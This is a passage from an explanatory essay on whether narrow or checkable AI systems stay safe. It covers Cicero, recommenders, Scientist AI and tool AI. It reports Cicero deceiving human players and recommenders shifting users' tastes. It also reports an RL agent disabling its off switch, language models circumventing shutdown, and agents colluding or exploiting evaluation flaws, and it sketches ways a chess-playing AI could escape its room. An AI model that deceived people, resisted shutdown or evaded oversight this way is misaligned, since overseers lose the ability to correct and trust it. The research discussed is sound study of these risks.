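In these grids, people appear only as a chance of interruption or a penalty. Meta's Cicero, introduced in 2022, had to predict real people and talk to them. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players need allies to get far, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

Cicero joins a planner to a language model, and goes through these steps each turn.

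1. It predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far. It also predicts what the other players expect it to do.
2. A planning algorithm called piKL looks for moves with a higher expected value, given what the others seem likely to do, but stays close to the way people play.
3. Cicero chooses the moves it intends to make, along with moves it would like other players to make.
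4. The language model writes messages that fit those intentions. According to Meta's *Cicero AI negotiates persuades and cooperates with people*, it has 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable settings) and trained on more than 40,000 human games.

In its basic form, piKL gives each action a a probability proportional to

τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is how likely a person would be to choose the action, u(a) is its expected value, and λ sets how closely to imitate people. Suppose a person in Cicero's position would support an ally 90 per cent of the time and attack the ally 10 per cent of the time, and that supporting is worth 1 and attacking is worth 2. If λ is 1, piKL attacks 23 per cent of the time. If λ is 0.25, it attacks 86 per cent of the time. The planner needs no taste for betrayal to do this, only a higher value for the attack and enough freedom to depart from human habits.

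*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game.

#### Was Cicero honest?

Meta described Cicero as largely honest with the people it spoke to. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* puts the claim differently, saying that it never "intentionally" lies. Meta had a basis for this, because the language model was supposed to write messages from the moves Cicero intended at that moment, so the planner could not invent a false intention for the language model to pass on. But Cicero was free to change its plan after sending a message.

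The survey *AI Deception* (2023) found many examples of deception by Cicero that Meta's paper had not reported. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England that it would defend the North Sea. In another, playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. It also told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

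These cases probably have different causes. A change of plan could explain the attack on Russia, since Cicero may have planned to keep the agreement when it made it. But Cicero had already decided on the invasion when it made its promise to England, so the method for keeping its messages consistent with its plans seems to have failed there. The claim about a girlfriend more likely came from imitation, because the language model learned from messages that people had written.

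Cicero's advantage seems to have come largely from choosing better moves, and it was not especially good at manipulating other players. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) compared players' messages with their moves to identify persuasion and deception. It describes Cicero's communication as more transactional than that of top human players, who put more effort into building alliances.

Even so, Cicero is better evidence for the coupling claim than a Go program outmanoeuvring its opponent. Cicero modelled people when it planned, and it misled them in ordinary language even though its designers had tried to make it honest. However, those people were its rivals in a game where players score by beating their rivals. Meta's staff, who could switch Cicero off, were not playing, and there is no report that it tried to influence them.

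Playing the board game Diplomacy no longer requires a specialised system. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that general-purpose language models played complete games without special training and became skilled at timing betrayals.

### Recommenders that change what people want

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show someone. Its outputs are about as limited as a Go program's, but its score depends on what people do next. A recommender that maximises engagement over a long period can raise its score by finding things people like, or by changing their tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy.

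In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this with simulated users. Each user's taste and each item is a direction on a circle, and engagement is higher the closer the two directions are. The recommender picks a mix of items, the user chooses one, and the user's taste then shifts towards tastes that seem likely to be easy to satisfy in future. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably, which makes them easier to keep engaged.

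Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise total engagement over time. To detect unwanted influence, they also asked how engaging users would have found the chosen items if their tastes had stayed as they were at the start, or had developed under random recommendations.

| What the recommender maximised | Engagement | Judged by starting tastes | Judged by tastes after random items |
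|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31 per cent. It did so by pushing users towards a narrow range of tastes, until they chose items that had no value by their original standards. The short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. This suggests that preventing a system from planning ahead reduces its unintended influence on people without eliminating it.

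Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender without having it practise on the users themselves. They first trained a neural network on recorded choices to predict how users would respond, then trained the recommender on those predictions. When they tested it on the original simulated users, it scored 6.40 for engagement and −1.24 when judged by the users' starting tastes. So a recommender can learn to shift people's tastes by training on a world model built from old records, much as MuZero learned to plan with a learned model of a game.

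The penalty largely solved the problem in the simulation. It also reduced engagement by 30 per cent, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight, and the penalised system engaged users less than the short-sighted one did. A company that earns money from engagement might not accept that loss.

The experiment shows that such influence is possible but doesn't show that it is common. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would benefit from shifting users' tastes. All the users started with similar tastes, and the recommenders could choose from only six mixes of items. Real people's tastes also depend on their beliefs about the world, which the simulation left out.

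### Whether the objective is to blame

These cases suggest that a system's narrowness protects people only as long as they are outside its world model. A2C could only move around a grid, and it still disabled its off switch. That grid is a far narrower domain than protein structure, so Marcus's explanation that AlphaFold is safe because its operating parameters are narrow also needs the condition that people are outside its world model.

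A sceptic could reply that all these systems had objectives that rewarded influence. This is a good reply for Cicero and the recommenders, because outwitting other players is part of Diplomacy, and a recommender rewarded for engagement scores higher if it makes people easier to engage. If designers chose objectives more carefully, a system might be able to model people without causing much trouble.

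Blaming the objective is a weaker reply in the case of the off switch. DeepMind rewarded the agent for reaching a goal quickly, and no part of the reward concerned the switch. Disabling the switch was worthwhile only because an interrupted agent can't reach the goal, which is an example of instrumental convergence. Almost any task would have given the agent the same reason to disable it, so blaming the objective comes close to conceding the argument from instrumental convergence.

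Rainbow did not disable the off switch, although it could have scored higher by doing so. Interruptions happened in its domain, but its estimates were calculated as if it would always be free to carry on. The world-model reading gives no reason to expect resistance in such a case, so Rainbow is not a counterexample to it. Testing the reading requires both an off switch in the system's surroundings and a learning rule that takes the switch into account.

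A more serious objection is that the grids are toy environments. The designers put a button within a few steps of the agent and gave it a million steps to discover what the button did. A real overseer is much harder to disable and would probably notice the early attempts.

Experiments with general-purpose models are more realistic, but their results are mixed. In one discussed by Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent or less for two of them, but only to 72 per cent for xAI's Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance,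 so some of it may have been confusion about which instruction mattered more. *ShutdownMod* (2026) lets an agent verify that a request to stop comes from an authorised operator, to remove another source of confusion.

Recommenders already in use could provide better evidence about narrow systems. YouTube and Meta have both worked on training them for long-term results. The recommenders' domain includes large numbers of real people, and their objective was chosen for commercial reasons rather than as a test. But when Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody had measured how much manipulative influence such systems have in practice.

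## What tasks that would transform the world require

Unlike Cicero and the recommenders, AlphaGo, AlphaFold and AlphaProof worked in domains without people. Some of them also worked under conditions that are rare outside games and mathematics. Go is a closed domain, a simulator computes the exact result of every move, and a kernel can check a finished proof. Any of these conditions might explain why the systems caused no trouble. If so, their record is reassuring about more powerful AI only if people can create the same conditions for much larger tasks, such as curing a disease or working out how to make AI safe.

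### Chess in a physical room

Yudkowsky calls a domain rich if people can neither search it fully nor be certain that a goal is out of reach. Go has far too many strategies for people to search, but they can still tell from its rules what is impossible. No series of legal moves can put a red stone on the board or send an email. Yudkowsky sketches a scale of richness from tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as abstract games up to the human brain, the Internet and the real world. He places tic-tac-toe played in the real world just above Go.

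His list of ways to win a chess game in a physical room shows why. The player could choose moves that suit the opponent's psychology, annoy the opponent or try to make them forget something. It could offer them sweets or promise to lose future games. It could drug or shoot them, swap pieces while they looked away, bribe the referees, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent seemed to have cheated. It could use badly designed circuits as a radio to get onto a nearby wireless network, then build a smarter agent there to finish the job. Or it might find another way to get whatever winning was supposed to achieve.

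Layzell's evolved circuits picked up radio signals, so the radio is less far-fetched than it sounds. But the circuits only received signals, and a search would be far less likely to find a way of sending a useful message to a network.

Nobody can list all the options open to a powerful AI, which is a problem for anyone who has to approve its plans. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because it relies on facts they don't know. Yudkowsky suggests assuming at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence could surprise people in this way if it had more options than a proof oracle. He doesn't explain how he got the figure, which looks more like a rule of caution than an estimate.

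AlphaGo also played in a physical room, where Aja Huang of DeepMind sat opposite Lee Sedol and placed the program's stones. As Arbital points out, every game and every computer is part of the real world. But AlphaGo's search tree did not represent the room, and nothing in its physical surroundings could change the score of its training games. Layzell's algorithm had no model of its surroundings either, but nearby equipment could raise a circuit's score. The closed domain therefore explains AlphaGo's good behaviour, as long as "domain" means what the search could represent and what the training could reward.

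A closed domain does not by itself prevent an agent from evading oversight if the overseers are inside it. DeepMind's grid with the off switch was closed and tiny, and A2C still learned to press the button that disabled the switch. Because the domain was closed, the designers could list everything the agent might do and see the danger beforehand.

No large real-world task is closed, but people can separate out parts that are. AlphaFold, for example, performs a single step of biology by predicting the coordinates of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. Yudkowsky told Ngo about a similar kind of system as an intermediate step towards science. It would reason about causes within one domain, which would be preprogrammed rather than learned in a general way, and it would do so in a separate part of its design. But somebody still has to choose the parts and combine the results, and that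 work takes place in the rich domain.

### What a simulator can contribute

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, using a simulator that applied the rules of Go without error. A learned model such as MuZero's can cover domains whose rules nobody can write down, but it makes mistakes in unfamiliar situations, which a search for something new tends to reach. A physical experiment avoids errors in modeling the physics, but it takes time and affects the real world. If testing a drug took five years and a company could test 100 at once, it would need 245,000 years to test 4.9 million.

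AlphaGo's exact simulator explains its strength better than it explains its good behaviour. MuZero planned without being given the rules and AlphaFold had no simulator of folding, yet neither resisted human oversight. By contrast, Carroll and colleagues' recommender learned to shift people's tastes by training on a learned model of users. In these cases, whether a system's model included people mattered more to its behaviour than how exact the model was.

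Better simulators would not necessarily make large tasks safe. A chip simulator models transistors, but a useful simulator of a company has to predict how customers, staff and regulators will react, and a good one would also predict when the board would step in. The more accurate it became, the more it would help a search find plans that the board would not stop.

Simulators still help with safety, because mistakes made in them hurt nobody and people can watch how a system behaves before letting it act. But in Langlois and Everitt's experiment, agents trained with an evolution strategy behaved properly in the simulation, then exploited a flaw when they did the real task.

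Nobody can build a complete simulator for new science in advance. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024), both at MIRI but writing for themselves, consider AI that could do research on the scale of curing cancer. Such an AI would need facts and skills that nobody had discovered or invented when its training ended. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, for example, had to invent Monte Carlo methods (calculation by repeated random sampling) during their work. An AI in their position would have to notice what it didn't know and then learn it, perhaps by reading a machine's manual or measuring a physical constant.

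### Four kinds of check

A theorem prover's kernel can usually check a proof within hours, for little more than the price of the electricity. If the kernel is sound, any proof it accepts is valid.

A binding test is still fairly cheap, but it takes days or weeks and settles only whether a protein sticks to its target.

A clinical trial shows much more about whether a drug is safe, but it takes years, can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and can still miss serious harms. Suppose a drug causes a serious side effect in one patient in 1,000. In a trial of 3,000 patients, the chance that nobody has it is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If ten million people then take the drug, about 10,000 will be harmed. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a further trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

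There may be no reliable way to test a research strategy. Suppose an AI advises a laboratory to spend the next five years on one approach to AI alignment. The laboratory pays five years of salaries before it sees the results, and even then they are hard to interpret, because the approach may have failed through bad luck or a rejected one might have done better. Until the results arrive, people can only judge the advice by reading the argument for it, and a persuasive writer can sway their judgment.

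Gillen doubts that AI tools would help people enough with this. In an online comment, he considers a plan in which an untrustworthy AI does research, people check the research with the best available tools, and the approved work is used to train the next AI. His guess, which could be tested, is that such tools might make people's evaluations 20 per cent more accurate when the AI is trying to mislead them. He calls this "so far from being enough".

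People could rely on AlphaProof because its outputs could be checked, but experts could not always have vetted AlphaGo's moves on the spot, so reliance on AlphaGo needs another explanation. Checkable outputs also affect behaviour indirectly, because a system can't raise its score by swaying people if a checker decides that score.

### Five tasks compared

| Task | Is the domain closed? | What can predict results? | How can people check the output? |
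|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a protein binder | Nearly, for a system that outputs only sequences | Learned models, which are unreliable for unusual proteins | A binding test, in days or weeks |
| Taking a drug to approval | No, it includes patients, doctors and regulators | Models of molecules and cells, but little that covers a whole patient | Trials over several years, which can miss rare harms |
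| Designing a chip | Mostly, until a factory makes it | Very good circuit simulators | Simulation and proofs in hours or days, then tests of the finished chip after months |
| Doing AI alignment research | No, it includes other AI systems and the people who judge the work | Experiments on weaker models, which may not carry over to stronger ones | Proofs and experiments for some parts, human judgement for the rest |
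| Running a company | No, nearly everything in it depends on people | Forecasts and past experience | Profits after months or years, which leave out many kinds of harm |

Designing protein binders and designing chips come closest to the conditions AlphaGo had. But a system that performs a nearly closed task may not be closed itself. ProteinMPNN can only output amino acid sequences, while Claude, which ran the binder campaign, can also write emails and code.

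Chip design is valuable and largely checkable, so it counts against any general rule that valuable work must be dangerous. (The checks can miss errors. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong because a few table entries were missing, and the recall cost Intel $475 million.) But chip design does not refute the task reading if that reading is about pivotal acts. A much faster chip could transform the economy, but it would stop nobody from building dangerous AI and would probably help more people do it. A cure for cancer would be one of the greatest achievements in history, but it would not reduce the danger Yudkowsky worries about. People who argue over whether safe AI could "transform the world" may disagree only because some mean producing enormous benefits and others mean preventing a catastrophe.

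Alignment research includes both work that can be checked and work that can't. Barnett and Gillen say that an AI useful for this research would have to make people's research 30 times as fast, which means doing about 97 per cent of the work. They expect this to require new mathematics, large experiments and extensive software engineering. At that speed, a year's worth of findings would arrive every twelve days, leaving people little time to judge whether the findings were sound.

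### How science differs from proving theorems

Ngo began the 2021 debate with theorem proving because it was a clear case, but his main interest was science. When Yudkowsky asked him to guess why science might be more dangerous, Ngo suggested that people have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor and added two more. An AI scientist has to model the real world to make hypotheses about it, and on many interpretations of science it also has to think up experiments.

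Yudkowsky describes choosing an experiment as a kind of planning. Suppose two explanations of a disease are equally likely. Experiment A would point to the right one 90 per cent of the time and experiment B only 55 per cent, so A is the better choice. This fits his general description of problem-solving as a search. The candidates are actions in a laboratory, the world model predicts what each will reveal, and the objective is to find the right explanation.

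Now suppose that a safety committee blocks experiment A half the time, which would leave the scientist with a guess. The chance of getting the right answer by proposing A is then

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%.

Experiment C needs no approval and gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, so the scientist chooses it. The committee may want exactly this choice, but the scientist's calculation still included the committee as something that lowers an experiment's score, like the overseers in the toy example of the discreet plan. A mathematician using a proof checker has no such committee to take into account.

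#### Data from somebody else's collider

Ngo thought there was a great difference between an AI that sees and hears through a body and one that receives a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The second AI could look for patterns in the file without having built the collider or decided what to measure. Yudkowsky accepted that this was significantly less dangerous, ranking it as more dangerous than mathematics and perhaps less dangerous than "active science". But he thought training might still produce an active scientist inside the system if that was a simple way to solve the problem, and he knew of no pivotal act that needed only the ability to find patterns in data.

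AlphaFold is close to the collider case, since it learned from structures that other people had measured and did not propose new experiments. Its success shows that an AI can contribute a great deal to science this way, but biologists still decide which proteins to study and what to do with the predictions. The binder campaigns were closer to active science, because Claude designed proteins for a laboratory to make and test, and the results depended on its choices.

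### Whether useful AI has to pursue outcomes

Barnett and Gillen argue that large scientific projects are tasks in the real world, full of obstacles that nobody predicted. A team designing a fusion rocket might have to test a supplier's steel and then renegotiate or find another supplier. People can't write down the steps for such a project in advance, so they have to specify it by its outcome. Barnett and Gillen define an outcome goal by the condition

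MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε.

Here a is the AI's early actions, s is the later state of the world, and g is whether the AI has achieved the goal. MI is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one variable from another, and ε is a small number. The condition means that once you know the later state of the world, you learn almost nothing more about whether the AI has achieved the goal by also learning its early actions.

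Any route to the outcome therefore counts as success. If the goal in the physical chess game is only for the board to show checkmate, swapping the pieces is as good as playing well. Designers can add constraints, but Barnett and Gillen expect a capable AI to find ways around shallow ones. For example, an AI that must never say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. Barnett and Gillen don't claim that a capable AI would ignore every constraint.

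Their list of comparable projects includes the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. AI has since proved theorems at least as difficult as Fermat's, with no known harm to anyone, although nobody has published a full account of how the systems behaved. Difficulty alone evidently doesn't determine how dangerous a task is. But mathematics has few obstacles like the bad batch of steel, so this evidence doesn't weaken most of the argument.

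#### Grace's weaker agents

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk (existential risk) case*, disputes the inference that a useful AI would have a strong drive towards a goal. A perfect maximiser would have reason to control anything that might help it, but no physical system could do the necessary calculations. Real systems fall along a spectrum, with a thermostat near one end and a machine that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit near the other.

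Grace thinks there may be many useful systems that make a result more likely without looking for strange new ways to achieve it. For example, a system could reliably tidy a house using a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". Nothing in that system would push it to become more single-minded. She adds that if strong maximisers cause damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to buy something weaker, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules.

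Yudkowsky had replied to this kind of proposal in 2021, when he asked Ngo why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. His answer was that reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. If ten features of a situation matter and each can take five values, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million, and a separate rule for each would fill a library. Barnett and Gillen likewise argue that working out a response when an obstacle appears takes less computing than preparing one for every possible obstacle.

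This objection is stronger against a machine that does cancer research than against one that tidies houses, because much the same obstacles come up in houses every day. A neural network also does not need a separate rule for every combination, because it can treat similar situations alike. How well it handles unfamiliar situations varies, as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones showed.

The disagreement is partly about how advanced AI will arise. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* suggests that an AI that rapidly rewrites itself would probably become a maximiser, whereas an economy of weaker agents building their successors might favour trust and reliability. Grace also imagined a future in which customers mostly wanted systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn inputs into outputs without pursuing a goal. The market has instead moved towards agents that work towards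 a result for hours or days. Those agents may still be far from maximisers, so her broader argument still stands.

### How much planning is too much

Ngo held that AIs can differ in how much they are able to reason about their effects on the world, and that training data may determine how much of this ability an AI has. It seemed to him that doing good science takes much less of it than running a company. Yudkowsky replied that the amount mattered less than the underlying machinery. He said that asking people in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine is not very different from asking them for a hundred million, because nearly all the difficulty is in making the first.

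Ngo also concluded from his point about human evolution that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky granted that this was true in a broad sense, but predicted that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how far they can push an AI's scientific ability before it also becomes able to take over the world.

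Ngo's argument applies better to AlphaFold than to the general models that now do research, because it depends on training that rewards science and little else. General models learn from text in which people bargain, deceive and compete for power, and developers then train them to complete long tasks. These models haven't had to survive among rivals, but their training still differs greatly from training on collider data alone.

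As an example of a limit that training might leave in place, Ngo imagined an AI that had trained on experiments lasting hours or days and would lose track of what it was doing if it ran for a week or a month. Yudkowsky mentioned a language model that trained on passages of about 380 tokens and then coped with about 4,000. The Claude agents that wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem worked for eleven days. Individual agents may have worked for much shorter periods, but developers can evidently get past such a limit, at least by organising agents into teams.

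Shah and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI can give real help with alignment before it plans deeply enough to be a mortal danger. If planning depth were scored on a numerical scale, Shah might expect real help at 4 and mortal danger at 7, with each precaution raising the danger threshold a little. Yudkowsky thinks worthwhile help starts at 7 or above. If planning deepens gradually, as Shah expects, people would have time to use systems between 4 and 7.

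Yudkowsky pressed Shah for concrete examples. Shah proposed an AI that inspects another neural network and gives its parts names people can understand. A second AI might rewrite the network as readable code, and a third might search for inputs that make a system misbehave, so that its developers could train it on them. To Shah, none of these seemed to need broad planning skills. Yudkowsky replied that he had already thought of many such ideas and did not expect them to be enough. He argued that better tools for reading a network would give people stronger evidence that it was planning to kill them but would not show them how to build one that wasn't.

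Someone who gives that reply concedes that such AI could be both safe and somewhat useful. The remaining disagreement is about how hard alignment is. If it takes only a moderately better view of what happens inside a network, AI can be capable enough to help with alignment and still be safe, but if alignment requires a new theory of minds, that may not be possible. Successful narrow systems provide little evidence about how hard alignment is.

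### Control by ordinary means

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in charge even of AI far more advanced than today's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity, predict that its largest effects will take decades, and expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling it. A summary on Mihail Velikov's website lists some of the control methods they have in mind, including audits, monitoring, automatic circuit breakers, and giving each system only the access it needs. None of these requires the AI to share people's aims. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that control without alignment is possible and does not "even seem particularly hard".

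They also think that extra intelligence helps less than people assume. In slides for a talk, Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like chess", where people are limited by how much they can calculate. In medical research, he says, they are limited by what anyone knows. The comparison of tasks above supports him, because no amount of planning can show what a drug will do over five years in people who have not yet taken it.

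A slow trial protects patients from a bad drug, but it doesn't supervise the AI that runs the laboratory in the meantime. Barnett and Gillen point out that a project worth years of human labour gives an AI many chances to do something irreversible. If its overseers restrict its access so that it can do only what they foresaw, it will get stuck at the first obstacle they did not foresee, and they will feel some pressure to give it more freedom. People also couldn't read everything such an AI wrote, so ordinary monitoring would largely mean relying on other software, as it presumably did in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run.

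Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable predictions that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion prediction matters more for the coupling claim, because an AI that cannot talk people into things has one less way to evade human oversight. A critical response, *AI is not normal technology*, describes both predictions as already false or soon to be.

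According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them that AI has changed the labour market slowly, but fears that it could quickly become dangerous in many areas, including cyberattacks and biology, because new abilities emerge without anyone planning them. Slow adoption would do little to contain such a danger if a few users could cause it.

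Narayanan himself may expect people to defer to AI a good deal. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which he foresees chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. The executives would remain formally in control, but they would need some way to recognise bad advice, and few tasks have weaker checks than running a company.

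### What evidence could settle

Many of these disagreements are empirical. Grace says this of her own, which concern how strongly training and the market push AI towards single-minded pursuit of a goal, and how much of that it takes to cause a disaster. Researchers could measure how much a scientific project slows down when an agent has no network access or must ask before each experiment. They could test Gillen's guess by planting flaws in AI-written research and counting how many the reviewers find, with and without AI help. They could also train small models only on recorded experiments and see whether the models get better at planning in other settings, though a negative result wouldn't rule out that larger models might.

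Yudkowsky's forecast to Shah is also empirical, but harder to test. He expects an AI's planning skill to carry over from safe tasks to extremely powerful ones, but its willingness to accept correction to fail along the way. Experiments on weak systems give only indirect evidence about this, and he thinks the first failure in a strong system would kill everyone.

How much AI has to accomplish depends partly on whether governments can coordinate, so measurements alone cannot determine it. If governments could agree to stop dangerous projects, nobody would need an AI that could stop those projects by itself, and people might want only binders, chips and proofs from AI for some time. Ngo was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about such coordination, but they barely discussed it.

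## Proposals to rely on narrow or checkable AI

AI systems that are narrow, or whose work is easy to check, could be enough for people who want only protein binders, chip designs and proofs. Several researchers think such systems could provide far more, perhaps nearly everything people want from AI. Some propose keeping each system's domain small, Yoshua Bengio proposes building a system with no goals, and others propose putting a proof checker between a powerful AI and the world.

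### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the term "tool AI" in 2011 and used Google Maps as the model, according to Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the best action. Karnofsky pointed out that programmers can almost always separate the calculation from the action and have the program just display the answer. This separation also means that turning a tool into an agent may take very little extra code.

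In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) says he thinks the worst danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to prevent anyone from building a system that has all three. An auction-bidding program has only autonomy, and a small language model has only generality. He describes AlphaGo as "capable but narrow and very controllable". Systems with two of the properties, such as self-driving cars, would be legal but would need more care.

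Aguirre's rule would confine some systems to a closed domain like AlphaGo's, but not others. A highly intelligent general system that only answers questions would satisfy the rule, even though it would know a great deal about people. It would be safe only because it is passive, and Yudkowsky's objection to AI that merely writes plans would still apply.

The main difficulty, which Aguirre acknowledges, is that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems to plan poorly, or to avoid questions about what to do.

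He relies more on the law. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. Those who could show that their system was weak, narrow or passive would face ordinary liability. Governments would also cap the computing behind any AI output at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total, and at 10²⁰ a second while the system runs. AlphaFold would be far below the cap, since it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4.

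Governments would have to keep lowering the cap for it to stay effective, as Aguirre acknowledges. He cites a finding that the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for general systems, after five years developers could do with 10²⁵ operations what had once taken 10²⁷. He also accepts that people would wait longer for some cures.

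### Specialised AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that AI could give people superhuman ability at every task without any single system having all those abilities. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, each service does a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Services would also develop new services, and the collection would be general in the way an economy is.

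Each service has a small domain, and people can inspect what passes between services. Aguirre recommends a version in which some parts may be black boxes, as long as none is close to being a general, autonomous intelligence.

But something has to coordinate the services, as Claude did in Anthropic's binder campaign, and the coordinator may not itself be narrow. A defender of Drexler could propose leaving coordination to people or dividing it among further services. Either approach suits a project with predictable stages better than one that keeps running into unforeseen obstacles.

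Services might also work together in ways their developers did not want. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) think people might be able to operate narrow agents safely if their abilities are limited enough, but warn that such agents could collude. They could do so without planning to. For example, suppose one service writes code, another reviews it, and the developer rewards both whenever a product ships on time. If one program in ten has a serious fault and the reviewer misses a tenth of the faults, one program in a hundred is released with a serious fault. But the shared reward favours code whose faults the reviewer overlooks, and a reviewer that overlooks them, so the share of faulty releases could rise towards one in ten. Developers can reduce this risk by training the reviewer separately and rewarding it only for finding faults.

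### Scientist AI

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop what he and his colleagues call Scientist AI. It would meet none of the three conditions. Its world model would cover the real world, including people, for which no exact simulator exists, and many of its answers would be hard to check. Its safety would come from having no goals. In Yudkowsky's description of search, the system would have a world model M but no objective U that ranks the states of the world.

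Bengio and colleagues say a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. A chess program has a goal because it picks moves to win. An image classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities does not favor one answer, such as "cat", over another. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to resemble the classifier.

It has two parts. The world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and the inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X. Written as a formula, the ideal estimate is

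P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) · P(T | D),

where D is the data and the sum runs over every theory T. A theory gets more weight if it predicted the data well, and half as much weight for every extra bit needed to write it down.

Suppose two theories about a chemical plant fit the data equally well, but one takes one more bit to write down. The shorter theory then gets a weight of 2/3 and the longer one 1/3. Opening a certain valve is harmless under the shorter theory but has a 90 per cent chance of causing an explosion under the longer one. A system that used only the best theory would classify opening the valve as safe. Scientist AI would use both theories and put the chance of an explosion at 30 per cent, so an operator who tolerates no more than 1 per cent would leave the valve shut.

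It could therefore serve as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the harm from each action they propose and blocking the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards. They plan to start by adapting existing language models, and later to train a system from scratch so that it does not learn bad habits by imitating people.

#### Why a predictor might influence people

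A system that only makes predictions may still have an incentive to influence the world. Suppose a well-known AI forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it forecasts a 5 per cent chance, customers stay calm and the chance really is 5 per cent. If it forecasts 99 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 99 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, but if training penalises the squared error, the average penalty is about 0.048 (0.05 × 0.95) for the first and 0.010 (0.99 × 0.01) for the second. A predictor that learned from the consequences of its own forecasts would score better by forecasting 99 per cent, which would make the bank likely to fail.

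According to Gwern's summary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an AI built to answer questions could make its task easier by simplifying the world or by getting people to ask easier questions.

Bengio and colleagues would deal with this by keeping the training objective independent of what the system's answers do in the world, and by asking the system for predictions about a world where it does not exist or has no influence. The drawback is that such predictions don't account for people acting on them. A navigation program built this way could recommend an empty road that soon fills with cars because drivers follow the recommendation.

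Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* argues that training is unlikely to produce a hidden agent by accident, because agents make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors. (ELK is the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows.) That is reassuring only if nothing in training favours agents. Programs that stay still during an inspection must also be a tiny share of all programs, yet Ofria's experiment produced them because his test rewarded them. The argument therefore depends heavily on keeping the objective isolated. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical version of the safety case.

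Users could also turn an honest predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, and then doing it. Bengio and colleagues suggest having another copy of the system screen questions and answers, but say laws will be necessary as well. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a system asked for the best plan has to consider all its owner's resources. One of the most useful may be the system itself, so the best plan might be to let it act.

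It is also uncertain how well Scientist AI would work. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular domains, using networks much smaller than the leading models.

### Answers with a certificate

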